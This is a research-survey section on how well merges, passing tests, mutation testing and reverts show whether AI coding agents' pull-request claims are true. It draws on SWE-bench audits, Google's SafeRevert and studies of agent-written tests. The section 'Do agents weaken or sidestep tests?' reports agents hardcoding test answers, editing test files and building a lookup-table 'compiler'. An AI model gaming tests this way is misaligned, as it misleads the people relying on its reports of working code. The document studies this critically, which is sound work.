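Another way to judge the merge decision is to inspect the merged code. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, did this for 1,210 merged agent bug fixes in Python repositories from AIDev. They ran SonarQube, a static-analysis tool that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, on each repository just before and just after the merge, and counted the warnings that the change introduced.

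The changes introduced 1,190 warnings in total:

| Type of warning | Number | Common example |
|---|---|---|
| Code smell (harder to read or maintain) | 1,059 (89%) | The same text typed out in several places |
| Security hotspot (needs a security check) | 83 (7%) | Use of encryption |
| Bug (likely to misbehave) | 48 (4%) | A function call with the wrong number of arguments |

Cynthia and colleagues conclude that merge success doesn't reliably reflect code quality. Their data support this insofar as maintainers merged code with visible faults, some of them serious. But the warnings were concentrated in relatively few changes. The figures for each agent add up to only 190 of 1,210 fixes (16%) that introduced any warning, and a single Cursor pull request produced 233 warnings. Larger changes had more warnings, and after adjusting for size, the differences between agents were not statistically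 significant.

The study includes only merged fixes written by agents, so it can't show whether agents' merged code is worse than people's, or whether maintainers merge the cleaner changes and reject the rest.

It also didn't test whether the bugs were fixed, and Cynthia and colleagues treat the warnings only as signs of risk. SonarQube doesn't have access to the user's request. In the calendar example, it could easily report no warnings for a fix that moves the clock the wrong way for Chile, or for an edit in a function that the export never calls. It might well flag the routine pasted into six files, although that fix works. Using warnings to label claims as false would therefore miss some false claims and mislabel some true ones.

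Some warnings are relevant to a claim. In Python, calling a function with the wrong number of arguments normally causes an error when that line runs. A warning about such a call in a repair is good reason to doubt that the repair works, but someone still has to check that the program reaches that line. Static analysis is better suited to claims about the code's text. If a description says "Removes all unused parameters", a tool that lists unused parameters can check the claim without waiting for anything to go wrong.

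## If the tests pass, is the claim true?

A passing test shows that the code gave the expected result in the cases the test covers. This is usually stronger evidence than a merge, because a test runs the code. However, a test suite can still pass wrong code, or fail correct code because it checks for something nobody asked for. When the agent also writes the tests, it may make the same mistake in the code and the tests.

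### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The best data on how far to trust a pass comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 issues that people have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. Software engineers screened SWE-bench Verified, the 500-issue subset that METR used, for clear descriptions and fair tests. An AI model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and it writes a patch. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, two groups of tests then decide whether the patch counts as correct:

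- Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it must now pass. This is meant to show that the patch resolves the issue.
- Tests that passed both before and after the human fix must keep passing. This is meant to show that the patch broke nothing else.

A single failure in either group sinks the patch. The tests come from the pull request in which a person fixed the issue.

SWE-bench is therefore a large trial of whether passing tests show that a claim is true, under conditions that favour the tests. People wrote the tests with the issue in mind, and at least one test fails without a fix. The model can't see or edit them, whereas an agent working on an ordinary pull request usually can.

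### Wrong patches that pass

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines 877 patches by three AI tools that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. By the benchmark's count, each tool had solved between 53.0% and 62.2% of the issues.

One weakness is that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix edited. Wang and colleagues ran all of the project's tests except flaky tests (which can pass or fail on the same code) and tests of coding style. They found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the human fix passed. One patch for Django, a web framework, changed how the program encodes session data in an old format. A test in a file that SWE-bench doesn't run failed, apparently because Django's existing decoder could no longer read the result.

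A project whose CI runs every test would have caught those 68. To look for wrong patches that no existing test catches, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for a case in which an AI patch and the human fix behave differently. It works in three steps:

1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the patched code.
2. It gives a language model both patches and the relevant code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
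3. It runs each new test 20 times on each patch, and keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the human fix. A difference isn't necessarily an error, since both versions can satisfy the request. Wang and colleagues therefore examined 77 of these patches by hand, using the issue, the human fix and a test that exposed the difference. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify which behaviour the user needed.

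From these results, they estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). If every undecided patch were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. PatchDiff can't find every difference, so both shares may leave out some wrong patches.

One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy lets users create a point from two coordinates and is supposed to reject imaginary ones. A user reported that with automatic evaluation switched off, it rejected the point (1, 2) for having imaginary coordinates. This happened because, with evaluation off, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part returned a value that Python treats as "true" whatever the number was, so SymPy treated every point as having imaginary coordinates.

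The human fix checked properly whether the imaginary part was zero. The AI patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off:

| Point | Evaluation | Correct result | Original code | AI patch | Human fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | On | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| (1, 2) | Off | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| (i, 1) | On | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| (i, 1) | Off | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |

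Both patches fix the user's complaint, shown in the second row. The AI patch fails on the case in the fourth row, which SWE-bench's tests didn't cover. PatchDiff generated a test that tried to create an imaginary point with evaluation off, and only the human fix raised the error.

"Real points no longer cause an error when evaluation is off" would be a true claim about this patch, but "Fixes the check for imaginary coordinates" would be false. Whether many of the other wrong patches did what they claimed also depends on what the claim was. Of the 22 wrong patches, 14 did what the issue asked but also broke or needlessly changed something else. Another 6 fixed the problem only for some inputs, and 2 contained plain coding errors. Passing tests were therefore better evidence that a patch addressed the complaint than that it was safe to merge.

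These figures also give a rough estimate of the share of wrong attempts that SWE-bench's tests catch. The three tools made 1,500 attempts in total, and 623 failed the tests. If all 623 were wrong, along with 11% of the passes, the tests caught about 87% of the wrong attempts. Counting the undecided patches as wrong lowers that to about 70%. Many of the failures were probably easy to catch, so the tests would do worse on code that already looks right to a reviewer.

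Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) found more wrong patches in an earlier study, *SWE-Bench+*. They compared 251 passing patches from a GPT-4 agent with the human fixes and judged that 78 (31.08%) were incorrect, incomplete or in the wrong place, and had passed because the tests were weak. Among the agent's passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, the figure was 25 of 112 (22%). The agent was weaker than the three later tools, which may explain part of the gap. Aleithan and colleagues also judged patches by reading them, without generating tests to demonstrate the faults, so they may have counted some unusual but valid solutions as wrong.

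METR's maintainers rejected a larger share of passing patches, about half, but they judged code quality as well as behaviour. Newer models may also differ from the tools Wang and colleagues studied. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, and we can't assume that 11% of those passes are wrong.

### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found that 59.4% had flaws in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

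In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the issue never mentioned. One issue was a request for a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The human fix added a function named "get_annotation", and the tests import that function by name. A patch that solved the problem without a function of that name would fail with an import error before the tests checked any diagrams.

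In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues in a root-finding function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but not the other two. A claim that such a patch fixes the described issue could still be true, because the failing tests check behaviour that the claim doesn't cover.

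The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and an unfair test is one reason a model might keep failing. The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. That is a minimum, since the audit didn't cover the other 362.

Unfair tests also change what a pass means. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the benchmark's human-written fixes or problem descriptions from memory. A high score may therefore partly reflect memorized answers, although a memorized fix can still be correct.

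OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249 (34.1%).

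Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages are shares of the whole benchmark. The 445 unflagged tasks are counted as sound, so any flaws the filter missed would raise the percentages.

A task can be "broken" because its tests are too strict, its instructions are unclear or misleading, or its tests are so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers picked thin tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. A model can still pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

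Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected patches can partly cancel out in a model's overall score. But if a researcher uses test results to label each patch's claim as true or false, the labels will contain both kinds of error.

### Tests that the agent writes

In AIDev's curated subset, the share of agent pull requests that added or edited a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July, according to *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026). Most of the rise came from Codex, whose share rose from 31% in May to 58% in July, while Devin's stayed at around a third. Haque and colleagues did not assess whether the tests were any good.

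A test that an agent derives from its own code can repeat the code's mistake. Suppose the agent working on the calendar leaves the original fault in place, runs the function and copies the output into a test:

```python
def export_hour(hour, summer_time):
    if summer_time:
        hour = hour + 1
    return hour

assert export_hour(15, summer_time=True) == 16
```

The user's 15:00 event should export as 15:00. The test's last line requires 16 because the function returned 16, so the test passes and "All tests pass" would be a true statement in the description. A test based on the user's report would have required 15 and failed.

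Language models are known to write tests that record what a program does instead of what it should do. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) cites controlled experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues in which model-written tests frequently did this.

A test also says nothing about code that it never runs. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran the test suites of projects that had merged agent changes and recorded which of the agents' new lines the tests reached. They first removed the agents' own test changes, to see how much the existing tests did:

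| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests measured | 213 | 1,664 |
| New lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Pull requests with code and test changes in which the agent's tests ran more of the new lines | 23 of 64 (35.9%) | 136 of 605 (22.5%) |

In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the new lines. If the agent added no tests to such a change, "All tests pass" would be true but would be almost no evidence that the new code works.

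The agents' tests often didn't run the new lines that existing tests missed. In Java, this was sometimes because the existing tests already ran every new line. In Python, agents mostly added tests that ran other code. Error handling was tested least in both languages, with tests missing over 80% of the new lines in the blocks that catch errors. The data come from mid-2025 and from projects that Dipongkor and colleagues could build automatically, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

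Even when a test runs the right line, it may not check the result. Estimates of how often agents' tests lack a proper check differ enormously:

| | Banik and colleagues | Milanese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | All of a pull request's edits to one test file | One newly added test |
| Code | Many languages, up to July 2025 | Java, January 2025 to April 2026 |
| What falls short | No check, or only a weak one, such as that a result exists | No explicit check at all |
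| Share of agents' work that falls short | 80.2% of 86,156 | 6.4% |

The second column comes from *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), which studied 114,134 merged pull requests. In pull requests without a detectable agent, 10.6% of tests had no explicit check, so agents did slightly better than people on this measure. Some of the difference may be because people more often put their checks in separate helper functions, where the study didn't count them.

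Much of the gap between 80.2% and 6.4% comes from what the two studies counted. Banik and colleagues looked only at the lines that each pull request added. If an agent renames a variable in a file full of good tests, they count that edit as having no check. They therefore also report results for new test files, where the added lines are the whole file. The share of these files with strong checks, such as a comparison with an expected value, ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Weak tests are clearly common, but the 80.2% figure doesn't measure the share of agents' tests that verify nothing.

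Agents also use more mocks, which stand in for real components and return prepared answers. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits that touched tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. Within the same repositories, the figures were 36% and 28%. Mocks are often sensible because they keep tests fast and predictable. But if the agent misunderstands how the calendar's time-zone service works and builds a mock on that misunderstanding, code with the same error will pass the test.

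### Do agents weaken or sidestep tests?

An agent that must make the tests pass can do so without fixing the code. It can change an expected result, delete a check, or write code that returns the right answers only for the test cases. Researchers have seen agents do all three, but it is much less clear how often this happens in real projects.

Milanese and colleagues measured the most visible form of weakening, in which an edited test loses all its checks. This happened to 0.79% of the tests that agent-supported pull requests edited (458 tests) and 0.49% of those in other pull requests (1,658 tests). The losses were concentrated in a few projects, and some may have been harmless because the checks had moved to a helper function. Milanese and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do. Their measure also wouldn't detect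 an agent that kept a check but changed its expected value from 15 to 16.

The same study found that pull requests with agents were less likely to delete tests than those without, when comparing changes of the same size within the same project.

Researchers can look for special-casing more directly by keeping some of a benchmark's tests hidden. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features as often as they liked. Hidden tests combined those features, as real use would. For a database, a visible test might check grouping alone, while a hidden one might join two tables, group the results and filter them.

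The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap tended to grow with task size. In the worst case among tasks with reference solutions longer than 25,000 lines, the program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

The gap measures how far visible tests overstate the quality of the work, not how often agents cheat. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as "reward hacking", or pursuing the score at the expense of the user's goal, which is more than their numbers can support. Some agents did cheat, including one that produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But others built features that worked separately and failed together, which can also happen when an honest attempt is unfinished.

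*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an environment in which agents can easily hardcode answers or edit the test files. Both Codex and Claude Code cheated explicitly in it. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Someone who suspects special-casing should read the code as well as run more tests, because a lookup table of answers is obvious in the code even if it covers the hidden cases.

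### When a pass is strong evidence

How much a passing test supports a claim depends on how often false claims also pass. Suppose that 10% of claims are false, as in the earlier revert example, and that 98% of the true ones pass a test. If 15% of the false ones also pass, a pass lowers the chance that a claim is false from 10% to 1.7%. If 90% of the false ones pass, it lowers the chance only to 9.3%.

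A test is most likely to separate true claims from false ones under three conditions.

**It failed before the change.** The copied calendar test doesn't meet this condition. It would pass on the old code too, because the fault was already there, so its success isn't evidence that the agent fixed anything. Anyone can check this by running the new tests on the old code. However, the test should fail for the right reason. A test of a new feature nearly always fails on the old code because the function it calls doesn't exist yet, even if the test checks nothing useful. For a bug fix, the test should fail in the way the user reported, such as by getting 16:00 instead of 15:00.

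**The test's author should work independently of the change.** The expected result should come from the issue, a published rule or another program, not from the new code. Tests written by a second agent aren't independent if it works out the expected results from the first agent's code. Even independent tests can check a different reading of the request, as the SWE-bench audits found. The tests should therefore match the claim in the description, because otherwise a failure may be unrelated to that claim.

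To be evidence for a claim, a test has to run the changed code under the conditions the claim covers and check the result. SWE-bench's tests for the SymPy issue were strong evidence that real points no longer caused an error, but they didn't cover imaginary points with evaluation off.

If the claim is that behaviour is unchanged, the relevant tests should pass both before and after the change. SWE-bench's second group of tests works this way.

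### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise, the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

Suppose the calendar sends a reminder when an event is 30 minutes away or less. The condition in the code is "minutes_left <= 30", and a tool creates four mutants:

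| Mutant | Test at 10 minutes (send) | Test at 30 minutes (send) | Test at 31 minutes (don't send) |
|---|---|---|---|
| minutes_left >= 30 | Killed | Survives | Killed |
| minutes_left < 30 | Survives | Killed | Survives |
| minutes_left <= 31 | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| Always send | Survives | Survives | Killed |

The test at 10 minutes kills one mutant out of four, a score of 25%. All three tests together kill all four. But the first test already runs the only line of code, so a coverage report would show 100% with one test or all three. This is why mutation scores are more informative about a test suite than coverage is.

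*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses this method to grade the tests that agents write. In one task, the mutant replaced the whole body of a function that applies rules to incoming mail with a single instruction to return zero. GPT-5.4 tested a case where every message had already been seen, so the correct behaviour was to do nothing. Its test checked that the function returned zero, made no calls and left both messages in the mailbox, and the mutant passed all three checks. The mutant failed the benchmark's reference tests, which used cases where the function had to mark messages as read, move them or delete them. *SWE Atlas* reports that the top models repeatedly wrote tests that covered a lot of code but checked the results too weakly to detect when it was broken.

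For a single pull request, the most useful mutant is often the old code. Undoing the agent's change and rerunning its tests shows whether they fail without the fix, which is the first of the three conditions. A tool can then mutate only the changed lines, which avoids running the whole suite against thousands of mutants. Some mutants survive because the edit didn't change what the program does, and a person may have to identify those.

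Mutation testing has two limitations that matter here. It can only alter existing code, so if the agent did not handle countries south of the equator, the tool has no line to change. It also treats the code's current behaviour as correct, so the copied calendar test, which wrongly requires 16, would score very well. The test would fail if the tool changed the added hour to two hours, subtracted it or reversed the summer-time condition, and each failure would count as a kill. Removing the added hour would also count as a kill, although that is the correct fix.

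## If a change breaks a test or is reverted, was its claim false?

A broken test or a revert does not necessarily mean the claim was false. A test that starts failing after a merge may be unreliable, or another change may have broken it. Maintainers also revert changes that worked, for instance because a customer no longer wants the feature. And a change can do what its description claimed but break something else, as the calendar fix did when it disrupted the payroll system.

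Anyone who uses a broken test or a revert as a label has to assume that the failure was real, that this change caused it, and that somebody reverted the change for that reason. Each assumption is sometimes wrong, and Google has measured how often some of them are wrong.

### When a test fails on the main branch

Most projects test a change before merging it, but large ones also test afterwards. According to *SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues, 2024), Google does this because its developers submit changes faster than its machines can run every test on every version. Google therefore tests the main code periodically, when it has capacity, and skips some tests in each round. If a payroll test passed at change 40 and fails at change 56, any of the 16 changes since the last pass could be responsible.

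A test can also fail after a merge even when nobody wrote a false description. Suppose the calendar agent's code calls a function that a colleague renames the same afternoon. Each change passes every test on its own branch, so the agent's claim that "all tests pass" is true of the code it tested, but the build breaks once the main code contains both changes.

Flaky tests add failures that no change caused. Google reported on its Testing Blog in May 2016 that about 84% of the switches from pass to fail in its post-merge testing involved a flaky test, although only about 16% of its tests were flaky. The share can be this high because flaky tests can fail in any run, even when nothing is broken. If 160 of 1,000 tests are flaky and each fails by chance in one run out of 30, a full run produces about five accidental failures. If a change also breaks one stable test, flaky tests account for about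 five of the six failures. The 84% figure is ten years old, and it isn't the share of false alarms, since a flaky test sometimes fails because a change broke something.

The usual remedy is to run the test again. A test that fails by chance one time in ten would fail three times in a row only once in a thousand, if the runs are independent. Henderson and colleagues found that they sometimes aren't, because the time of day or the load on a machine can affect several runs in the same way.

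Rerunning can also hide a real fault. The new code may itself be unpredictable, for example if two operations finish in an order that varies between runs. When the rerun passes, the team may blame a flaky test and leave a false claim unflagged. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies of Flaky Tests* (2021) describes a wider effect, in which developers lose trust in their tests, ignore the results and merge features that contain real failures.

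### Finding the responsible change

If one of 16 changes broke a test and the test is reliable, a tool can find the culprit in four runs. It first runs the test on the middle version. If the test fails, the culprit is in the first half, and if it passes, the culprit is in the second. The tool repeats this until one change is left. If the test is flaky, a single accidental failure can send the search into the wrong half, and the tool then identifies a change that didn't break the test.

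Google's tool, Flake Aware Culprit Finding, keeps a probability for each suspect instead of ruling any out. It starts with an estimate of how often the test fails by chance. Suppose that estimate is 10%, the culprit is equally likely to be in either half, and the test fails on the middle version. The test was certain to fail there if the culprit is in the first half, but had only a 10% chance of failing if the culprit is in the second, so the probability of the first half rises from 50% to 91%. Another failure on the same version raises it to 99%. The tool keeps running the test on different versions until one suspect's probability passes 99.99%, or until it classifies the original failure as chance.

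In practice the tool is slightly less accurate. Google checks a random sample of its verdicts by rerunning the tests many times, later and in different orders. Over 28 days in late 2023, 99.54% of the verdicts were right. *Who Broke the Build?* (Ziftci and Reardon, 2017) tested an earlier Google method, which ranked the suspects, on 140 projects. The true culprit was in the top five, out of thousands of candidates, 82% of the time. That greatly narrows a developer's search, but a researcher who labelled only the top suspect as the culprit would be wrong at least 18% of the time.

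Even the 99.54% figure is less reassuring for labels, because each search concerns one test, while a label concerns one change. When Henderson and colleagues grouped the verdicts by blamed change, only 77.37% of those changes were real culprits.

In an invented example, 20 changes each break 50 tests, and the tool correctly traces all 1,000 failures. In five more searches, it names five different changes that broke nothing. The tool is right in 1,000 of 1,005 searches (99.5%), but only 20 of the 25 changes it names (80%) broke a test.

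### What Google requires before an automatic revert

If Google had automatically reverted every change the tool named, it would have removed 300 to 500 changes a day, including roughly 20 to 130 that had not caused the failure. The author of a wrongly blamed change then has to investigate another team's tests, which the change should never have affected. Google therefore required failures in at least ten tests to be traced to the same change before reverting it, because a change that is really at fault often breaks many tests, while the tool's mistakes are scattered across different changes.

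SafeRevert replaces this count with a machine-learning model that estimates whether a named change is a real culprit. The model uses the number of failing tests that led to the change, their type and past flakiness, and the number of suspects at the start of each search. It also uses features of the change itself, including its size, its number of reviewers and the words in its description.

Henderson and colleagues consider a change safe to revert if the chance that it is a true culprit is more than 99%. They accepted a method only if wrongful reverts made up less than 1% of all its reverts, numbered fewer than 14 in the final trial, and never exceeded five in a day.

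Their data covered 25,137 changes that the tool had named over about three and a half months, each with a label from later reruns. The last two weeks served as the final trial:

| | Ten-test rule | SafeRevert |
|---|---|---|
| Real culprits it would revert | 860 | 1,823 |
| Innocent changes it would revert | 13 | 9 |
| Wrongful share of reverts | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of all real culprits reverted | 26.3% | 55.7% |

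The trial used recorded data because Google was still building the live system. In earlier tuning, the tests' history of flakiness was the most useful information. Without it, the share of real culprits that the model could identify fell from 61% to 39%. Models given only the change, including its description, never met the safety limit.

SafeRevert still leaves 44% of the real culprits for people to deal with. Many of these probably broke only a few tests, so a list of automatic reverts would over-represent changes with wide effects. Changes to core libraries, which many programs share, can break many tests, but the tool is also more likely to wrongly identify them as culprits. Earlier revert systems were so inaccurate that core library authors opted out.

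### A real culprit with a true claim

Suppose the calendar fix really did break a payroll test, because payroll had been compensating for the old fault. If payroll reads one of the other exports, the failure is evidence against the claim "Other exports are unaffected." It also suggests that the change fixed the old fault, as claimed.

Sometimes the request is mistaken. Microsoft describes an example from dotnet/runtime, the repository for the core of its .NET programming platform. An issue proposed that .NET should reject certain text-search patterns it had always accepted, and a maintainer assigned it to GitHub Copilot's coding agent. The agent made the change and edited the tests that it broke. When the maintainer read those edits, he realised that the old behaviour was intentional and closed the pull request. The agent had done what the issue asked, so if he had noticed only after merging,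 the project's history would show a broken test and a revert for a change whose description was accurate.

### Why maintainers revert changes

Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016), in *Why are Commits being Reverted?*, studied two commercial smartphone projects at Sony Mobile and four open-source projects. They searched each project's history for the standard message Git writes when someone uses its revert command. The message includes the ID of the reverted commit, so they could match each revert to the change it removed. They then read the messages and, where necessary, the review discussions to find out why the changes were reverted.

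| Project | Commits | Reverted | Reverts with a known reason | Known reasons that were external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Mobile X | 17,537 | 3% | 406 of 513 | 80% |
| Sony Mobile Y | 10,674 | 5% | 414 of 544 | 86% |
| Android Lollipop | 75,452 | 1% | 266 of 970 | 29% |
| Android Marshmallow | 67,445 | 2% | 338 of 1,038 | 28% |
| Gerrit (code-review tool) | 7,151 | 0.6% | 42 of 42 | Under half |
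| git-repo (tool for Git) | 677 | 1% | 7 of 7 | Under half |

An "external" reason for a revert involves people or code outside the team, such as customers or suppliers. Sony Mobile built its software on frequently changing code from Google and Qualcomm. Its developers added temporary workarounds while they waited for a supplier to fix a bug, then reverted them when the official fix arrived. In Android, the main reasons for reverts were failed builds and new bugs.

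Shimagaki and colleagues found 13 reasons in all. Their division into internal and external doesn't show whether a claim was false, since a user's complaint is external and a wrong bug number is internal. The reasons can also be sorted by what they imply about the claim:

| Reason for the revert | What it implies about the claim |
|---|---|
| Incomplete fix, or a misunderstanding of how to solve the problem | The claimed fix is probably false, or too broad |
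| New bug, or a failed build | The change broke something, but the claimed fix may be real |
| Complaint from a user | It depends on the complaint |
| Wrong bug number, or a mistake in submitting the change | The description or its links may be wrong although the code works |
| Temporary workaround no longer needed, feature dropped, solution overtaken by other changes, restructuring, clash with a supplier's code, end of an investigation, or handling of release branches | Little or nothing |

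At Sony Mobile, most reverts with a known reason belong in the last row. A revert there would be much weaker evidence of a false claim than in the invented project of 1,000 changes, where 69% of the reverted changes had made false claims. In Android, a revert is more likely to mean that something went wrong, but the problem is often with the build or with other behaviour.

The time before a revert can suggest the reason for it. In both Android projects, reverts for new bugs took a median of one day. Reverts of solutions that other changes had superseded took a median of 67 days in one project and 28 in the other. But reverts after user complaints also took weeks (medians of 32 and 22 days), so counting only quick reverts would miss some of the false claims that users discover.

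The reason for a revert is also missing more often than not. Shimagaki and colleagues could classify only 47% of the reverts they studied, and about 30% of those in Android. In one Android review, a developer couldn't remember the reason for an earlier revert, and a colleague replied that this was why people should add a comment. The available reasons seem fairly reliable. When the researchers asked Sony Mobile's developers about 81 reverts, the developers' answers matched the researchers' reading in 71 cases.

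### Reverts that a search misses

A search for Git's standard message finds only the reverts that carry it. Some studies look at the titles of pull requests instead. Suppose the calendar fix is pull request 212, and its maintainer removes it in one of these ways:

| What the maintainer does | Search for Git's message | Search of pull request titles |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Git's revert command and keeps the standard title and message | Finds it | Finds it |
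| Deletes the new lines by hand in "Revert #212" | Misses it | Finds it |
| Includes a standard revert commit in "Payroll fixes" | Finds it | Misses it |
| Restores one of the two files by hand in "Correct pay records" | Misses it | Misses it |
| Replaces the code during "Rewrite time-zone handling" | Misses it | Misses it |
| Turns the new code off with a setting | Misses it | Misses it |

Watanabe and colleagues found that many agent pull requests have several purposes. A maintainer may therefore remove only the part that failed. A partial removal is more informative than a complete revert because it helps to show which of the claims was false. However, it is less likely to carry the standard revert message, so a search for that message is more likely to miss it.

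A program could find more removals by comparing the code itself, checking whether a later change deletes the lines an earlier change added and restores the lines the earlier change deleted. Researchers would still have to decide how much of a change must be undone before it counts as removed, and a later improvement to the same lines can look much like a removal. Shimagaki and colleagues didn't estimate how many reverts their search missed.

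The searches can also overcount reverts. Maintainers sometimes revert a revert, which restores the original change, and one Android commit had two reverts because developers removed it separately on two branches. If a change later returns without edits, its claim probably wasn't the problem, but if developers correct it first, the corrections may show what the problem was.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

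If human review filters out false claims, a company that reviews less should see more reverts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized customer-support software company where human review fell sharply. The company pays for AI coding tools without usage limits, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

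The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, up from almost none. The total number grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
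|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%. He et al. say this is weak evidence about quality, because a merge no longer means the same thing once review becomes lenient or automated. They consider events after the merge more informative, arguing that reverts and follow-up fixes should have increased if weaker review had let more defective code through.

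The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company and didn't rise for individual developers when they started using AI. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made an estimated 1.4 times as many revert pull requests as before, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

These figures count pull requests that undo another change, not pull requests that were later undone. After the target was set, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, allowing for author, month and size. This shows only that developers' reverts seldom carry the AI label, perhaps because reverting takes a single command and needs no AI. The result would be the same if every one of those reverts had removed AI-written code, so it doesn't show that maintainers revert AI code less often, as the paper's "Quality" heading might suggest.

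The company-wide share includes all reverts, whoever wrote them, but it falls when the number of pull requests grows. Suppose maintainers revert 2% of changes, always three months after the merge, and the number of pull requests grows by 10% a month, which would triple it in a year. Each month's reverts come from the smaller batch merged three months earlier, so they equal only about 1.5% of the current month's pull requests. That is a quarter lower than 2%, even though the code hasn't improved. The share would fall further if the people who notice faults couldn't keep up with the extra changes. A better measure would be how many of the changes merged in each month were undone within a fixed period.

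For each pull request merged after the target was set, He and colleagues also checked whether its author opened a bug-fix pull request in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. AI-labelled pull requests were 5.3 percentage points more likely to be followed by such a fix within 7 days. On its own, this would suggest that AI code needs more repair.

But someone who uses AI heavily may open more pull requests of every kind. To test this, the study used new-feature pull requests as a placebo, an outcome that faulty code shouldn't affect. AI-labelled pull requests were also 4.8 points more likely to be followed by a new-feature pull request. The effects on fixes and features differed by 0.3 points after 7 days and 0.6 after 14, and neither difference is statistically significant. These developers were busier in general, with no sign that they were spending more of their effort on fixes.

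The placebo prevents a false alarm, but it can't show that the AI code was sound. A bug fix by the same author followed 45.5% of pull requests within a week, and most of those fixes presumably had nothing to do with the earlier change. The published p-value (0.78 at 7 days) implies a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. If only 2% of changes really needed a fix within a week, that rate could double without showing up in the comparison. The method also misses fixes by other developers. Verified follow-up fixes, such as those in Takerngsaksiri et al., link a repair to a particular change and avoid some of these problems.

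Bug fixes rose faster than features, which is harder to reconcile with stable quality. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers made an estimated 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, and 2.1 times as many for features. He et al. can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI code or older faults. Developers could plausibly have been clearing a backlog, since Microsoft found that 20% of the issues linked to the agent's pull requests at dotnet/runtime were more than two years old. AI tools also write more consistent titles, which makes their fixes easier to count.

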